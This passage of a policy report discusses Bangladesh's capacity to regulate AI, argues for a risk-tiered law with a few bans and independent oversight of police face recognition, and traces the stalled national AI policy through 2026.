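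- Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an ethics council that does not exist either.

The Rwandan funding figure is from the policy's first year, so funding may have improved since. The staffing comparison is also rough, since the AI Office serves a whole continent and leaves much of the enforcement to national authorities. But Bangladesh's record supports their pessimism. Wasif writes that almost nothing came of the detailed roadmaps in Bangladesh's 2019–2020 AI strategy. In August 2026, four months after parliament passed the data protection act, American companies were still asking the government to set up the data authority, according to BSS's *Rehan Asif Asad outlines govt's five priorities for ICT, telecom* (2026).

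Farig Sadeque, an assistant professor at BRAC University, went further at a meeting in Dhaka organised by the policy institute IID. He wanted the country to build up its hardware and expertise before introducing governance measures. Chowdhury and Das oppose waiting because biased credit decisions and abusive deepfakes are already hurting people. They recommend one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants, government databases that can exchange data, and a focus on two or three sectors.

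That advice fits a risk-based law quite well. The main reply to the argument about capacity is that risk tiers let a weak regulator concentrate on a few dangerous uses of AI and ignore most others, such as spam filters, translation apps and shopping recommendations. Bangladesh's central bank already supervises the country's 60 or so banks, and its staff could plausibly read an impact assessment on credit scoring from each, even if they needed outside help with the statistics. The World Bank's handbook on AI strategy, which Wasif cites, likewise advises countries with little regulatory capacity to use the institutions they have.

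The reply works only if somebody sorts the systems by risk correctly. A company can save money by describing its product as low-risk, and an understaffed regulator may never check. Parliament could reduce this problem by listing specific uses, such as credit scoring by banks, instead of giving a general definition of high risk that lawyers can argue over. But harmful uses outside the list, perhaps including recruitment software, would go unregulated for years.

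Risk tiers help much less with the police. A ban on live face recognition takes little technical skill to enforce, since an inspector only has to establish whether the police are running such a system. But inspectors must be able to enter a police control room and publish what they find, and officials on loan from a ministry are unlikely to do that. The regulator would need legal independence from the government, with its own budget and a head whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, and hiring more engineers would not substitute for that.

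The European risk tiers would therefore suit Bangladesh better than the European system for administering them. A short first act could ban a few uses of AI and require impact assessments for its use in bank lending and one or two public services. It could give each job to an existing supervisor, because seven new bodies would compete for the same few specialists. It could also require police to get a judge's approval to use face recognition, which would not need a new agency.

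### Where the policy stands

The interim government kept missing its own deadlines for the national AI policy. In DigiBanglaTech's *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election* (2025), the ICT secretary admitted that the policy might not be ready by the new year but promised it before the February election. According to Hossain's *Bangladesh pledges maiden AI policy at DCO General Assembly in Kuwait* (2026), he told a conference in Kuwait a week before the vote that he hoped to have the policy in place that month. The government left office without finalising it.

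In July 2026 the new government's telecoms and IT minister, Faqir Mahbub Anam, told a meeting in Shanghai that Bangladesh was formulating a "human-centric" AI policy, according to The Financial Express (2026). But on 9 August Rehan Asif Asad, the prime minister's adviser on telecoms and IT, said that work on a national AI policy would begin in the fourth quarter. This suggests that the government may be starting again rather than finishing the January draft. Neither man is known to have said what would happen to the four tiers or the bans.

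Asad said a joint team from the private sector, government, universities and research would write the policy. He did not mention civil society, whose exclusion was the main complaint of Transparency International Bangladesh and Article 19 in 2024.

In the latest official statement, a speech on 5 November, President Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir said that Bangladesh should take a leading role in AI innovation instead of merely using the technology (The Bangladesh Today, *President calls for making Bangladesh capable of AI adoption, innovation*, 2026). By early December the government did not appear to have published a new draft, and it had set no public date for an AI act.
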